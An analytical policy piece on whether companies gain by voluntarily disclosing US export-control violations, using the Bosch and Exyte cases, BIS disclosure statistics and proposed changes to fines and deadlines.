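Someone else may also report the violation first. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives credit for a disclosure only if it arrives before the government has the information from another source. Suppliers and competitors have a reason to report violations because, since 2024, a company whose tip about someone else leads to enforcement can earn credit in a later case of its own.

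If only money matters, reporting pays when:

Chance of being caught > cost of reporting ÷ cost of being caught

The highest base penalty for a non-egregious case is half the transaction's value if the company discloses the violation and the full value if it doesn't. If BIS imposed that penalty, reporting would lower a company's expected penalty only if its chance of being caught otherwise was above 50%. If BIS instead fined companies that didn't report the statutory maximum of twice the transaction's value, the threshold would fall to 25%.

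### Avoiding prosecution

A company that may have broken the law wilfully also has to consider the Justice Department, which adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime in March 2026. Gonzalez and Kleiner (2026), in *Bosch Case Provides First Glimpse of NatSec Application of Department-Wide CEP*, explain that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct.

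The current policy gives export violators better terms than they had before. Under the National Security Division's previous policy, a company that met the conditions could generally expect a non-prosecution agreement rather than a decision to drop the case.

Reporting to BIS alone may not be enough to earn credit from prosecutors. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, says companies should send reports of possible export crimes to the Justice Department's National Security Division. Some disclosures to other agencies may still earn credit, according to Mondaq, but relying on this exception is risky. A company that considers its mistake innocent, however, may not want to invite prosecutors to examine it.

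The policy also leaves individuals open to prosecution. An executive who approved an illegal sale may help decide whether the company reports it, and could face charges if it does.

### The Bosch case

Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries made 109 unlicensed sales to Huawei, worth $72.4 million. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), Bosch Sensortec sold $70.4 million of motion and pressure sensors for phones, cars and other products. ETAS sold $1.9 million of software that protects data in vehicles.

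The sensor violations began with an email in August 2020, eight days after BIS widened its rule on foreign-made products for Huawei. A compliance employee in Germany wrongly told Sensortec that its sensors were exempt if they had less than 25% US content. That test concerns the parts inside a product, but the new rule concerned the equipment used to make it. Compliance staff separately and wrongly told ETAS that the rule did not cover software.

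Sensortec relied on the email for four years despite repeated warnings:

- In September 2020, a contractor that assembled and tested chips told Sensortec to assume that the rule covered its work.
- That same week, Bosch's US compliance staff sent questions that would probably have exposed the error. A senior Sensortec executive replied that the products were not affected and that his team was too busy.
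- In February 2021, another compliance employee correctly advised a factory that products made on one supplier's machines could not go to Huawei. The executive sent the factory the old email, and the factory signed the supplier's compliance certificate anyway.
- In June 2023, a chipmaker told Sensortec that it would need authorisation to sell Huawei anything containing the chipmaker's products. It mentioned the $300 million fine BIS had imposed on Seagate two months earlier over sales to Huawei. Sensortec's managing director concluded that the chipmaker was an unsuitable supplier.

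The company continued its illegal sales to Huawei for 15 months after that last warning, even though its management knew about one of BIS's largest fines, which involved the same customer. Someone else could easily have reported the violations first, since several suppliers knew enough to alert BIS.

Once Bosch recognised the problem, it stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and reported itself to both BIS and the Justice Department before finishing its own investigation. It also added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost about $10 million a year. BIS no longer lets companies count such spending towards a fine.

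#### What Bosch paid

BIS fined Bosch $36,184,680, half the value of the sales. As a condition of not prosecuting, the Department of Justice (2026) required Bosch to give up its pre-tax profit of $11.4 million. But the two agencies credited each other's payments:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Profit the Justice Department required Bosch to give up | $11,430,098 |
| Part covered by Bosch's payment to BIS | $7,829,069 |
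| Remainder due to the Treasury | $3,601,029 |
| BIS fine after credit for that remainder | $32,583,651 |
| Total Bosch paid | $36,184,680 |

Giving up its profits therefore did not increase the total Bosch owed, which was still about 3.2 times what the company had earned from the sales.

The Justice Department announced on 17 June 2026 that it would not prosecute Bosch. This was the National Security Division's first such decision under the new policy. The department cited the company's disclosure, cooperation and remedial work, and considered the BIS fine adequate punishment. It can reopen the case if new information changes its assessment.

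How much Bosch gained from this decision is uncertain. To convict the company, prosecutors would have had to prove that it acted wilfully, and Bosch maintained, according to their letter, that it had only made mistakes. The prosecutors decided "not to investigate further", so Bosch may have avoided a long investigation rather than a likely conviction.

### What lawyers conclude from Bosch and Exyte

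Exyte also reported itself and cooperated, but BIS still charged it and fined it $1.5 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke called the case unusual, because the goods were not sensitive and outside distributors had handled the transfers. BIS officials had often reassured companies that they rarely fined those that came forward. The firm warned that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if BIS becomes harsher.

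Torres Trade Law reached the opposite conclusion, that disclosure appeared to have reduced Exyte's fine from a possible maximum of more than $5 million. The maximum calculated earlier was about $8.45 million, which would make the apparent reduction larger.

Lawyers have been more positive about Bosch. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, saw tangible benefits in its decision to disclose. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) emphasises the value of reporting early and of reporting to prosecutors as well as BIS. The Bosch case showed that a company could avoid prosecution even after years of profitable sales. The National Security Division had also declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma in 2024, but that case involved a rogue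 employee and no apparent profit for the company.

Gonzalez and Kleiner were more cautious, because prosecutors might treat a company less leniently if its conduct looked more serious than Bosch's mistakes.

BIS treated the two companies more alike than these reactions suggest. Bosch paid 50% of the value of its sales and Exyte 53%. Much of the disagreement comes from lawyers comparing the fines with different outcomes. Both companies did well compared with the statutory maximum, but badly compared with the many companies that receive a warning letter after disclosing.

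A company deciding whether to report is choosing between the likely results of reporting and of staying silent. Neither case shows what silence would have led to, because nobody knows whether BIS would have found the violations anyway.

### How many companies report and what happens to them

BIS released detailed figures for 2004 to 2006, which the Export Law Blog reproduced:

| Year | Disclosures filed | Resolved | No violation found | Warning letter | Administrative sanction |
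|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 78 | 63 | 18 | 37 | 8 |
| 2005 | 148 | 98 | 44 | 52 | 2 |
| 2006 | 141 | 47 | 23 | 24 | 0 |

About 5% of the resolved disclosures ended in a sanction, such as a fine. The true share may have been higher, because BIS had not yet resolved 43% of the disclosures it received, and serious cases usually take longer. The blog also noted that BIS, in a second set of figures, listed many more disclosure cases as "resolved administratively" without explaining the difference.

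Later figures also suggest that fines were rare. Around 2016, BIS said that fewer than 3% of disclosures had historically led to a civil penalty, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

The bills now before Congress have a rough precedent in late 2007, when the maximum civil fine rose from $11,000 per violation to the greater of $250,000 and twice the transaction's value. FreightWaves' *Self-disclosures continue to roll into BIS* reported afterwards that the agency had already received 92 disclosures in the period then under way. The higher maximum did not stop companies from reporting, but this count alone can't show whether more or fewer did so.

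The Biden administration's attempts to encourage disclosure had mixed results at first. In 2023 BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures since its June 2022 reforms, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. By September 2024 BIS was reporting nearly 30% more disclosures of significant violations and nearly 20% more useful tips about other companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the meantime, BIS had also fined Seagate and made failure to disclose an aggravating factor, so the increase could have several causes.

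#### Whether 2025 and 2026 were different

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not say in its fiscal 2025 report how many disclosures it received. Its counts of warning letters and fines do not separate companies that reported themselves from those the agency caught. The figures therefore do not show whether companies became more or less willing to report.

Fines on four companies that disclosed give some idea of how BIS has treated them:

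| Company | Date | Value of transactions | Fine | Fine as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | November 2024 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | December 2024 | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, partly suspended | 49% |
| Exyte | January 2026 | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Bosch | June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

The Trump administration fined Exyte and Bosch about half the value of their transactions, but the Biden administration had already fined Integra a similar share. Only GlobalFoundries was fined a different share. These four cases therefore do not show that the new administration is harsher towards companies that report themselves.

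The larger change came with the September 2024 guidelines. Before then, the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation could not exceed $125,000. Bosch's base penalty for 109 violations would therefore have been at most $13.6 million, little more than a third of what it paid. The 2024 rule greatly increased the penalties for companies that disclose large transactions, although it also increased them for companies that are caught.

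### How the bills in Congress would affect the choice

Raising the maximum fine increases the fines for companies that don't report their own violations. In egregious cases, it also increases the fines for companies that do, because the discounted fine is a share of the maximum.

Suppose a company made one unlawful shipment worth $5 million. Besides the BIS penalty, being caught would cost it $10 million in legal fees, lost business and possible criminal penalties, which it could avoid by reporting. The table shows how likely detection must be for the company to gain by reporting, if BIS imposes the highest base penalty.

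| How BIS would treat the case | Current law | With the maximum at four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious if disclosed, egregious if BIS finds it | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Egregious either way | 25% | 33% |

The bills encourage reporting when disclosure keeps a case from being judged egregious. The company would still pay $2.5 million if it reported, but its penalty if caught would rise from $20 million to $30 million.

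The bills discourage reporting when a case would be considered egregious whether or not the company reports it. The cost of reporting would double from $5 million to $10 million, while the cost of being caught would rise by only 50%. Higher fines could therefore lead some companies not to report the violations BIS most needs to know about.

A company often can't predict how OEE will treat its violation, because OEE decides only after the company reports it. BIS could remove that uncertainty by basing the penalty on the transaction's value in every disclosed case. But that would let a company that deliberately broke the law limit its fine by reporting the violation.

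The proposed ten-year deadline for bringing cases would make staying silent riskier. Suppose a company discovers an illegal shipment four years after making it and has a 5% chance of being caught each year. Under the current five-year deadline, it would have to stay silent for one more year, with a 5% risk of being caught. Under a ten-year deadline, it would have to stay silent for six more years, with a total risk of about 26%.

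In the egregious case, that is just enough for companies to gain by reporting at current fines, where the threshold is 25%. If Congress also raised the maximum fine, the threshold would rise to 33% and companies would again do better by staying silent. In the case that becomes egregious only if BIS finds it, both changes would encourage reporting.

A longer deadline could also make disclosure more expensive for repeat violators, who might have to pay for ten years of violations instead of five.

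### What figures would settle the question

BIS could start by publishing how many disclosures it receives each year, how many concern significant violations, and how it resolves both those cases and the rest. It would also need to publish the value of the transactions, so that companies could compare fines for similar violations with and without disclosure.

Those figures would leave out companies that didn't report their violations. BIS learns about some of them when it investigates a violation and finds internal emails showing that the company already knew. If such cases became more common relative to disclosures after Congress raised the maximum fine, that would suggest higher fines were discouraging reports, though BIS would have to allow for any change in its ability to find violations.

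BIS may already have the data for a better test. The old $125,000 limit affected only transactions worth more than $250,000, because half the value of a smaller one was already below the limit. When BIS removed its limits in 2024, potential fines rose much more for large transactions than for small ones, whether or not the company reported the violation. If disclosures of large transactions have since fallen relative to small ones, higher fines probably discourage reporting on balance. If they have risen, fear of being caught probably has the stronger effect.
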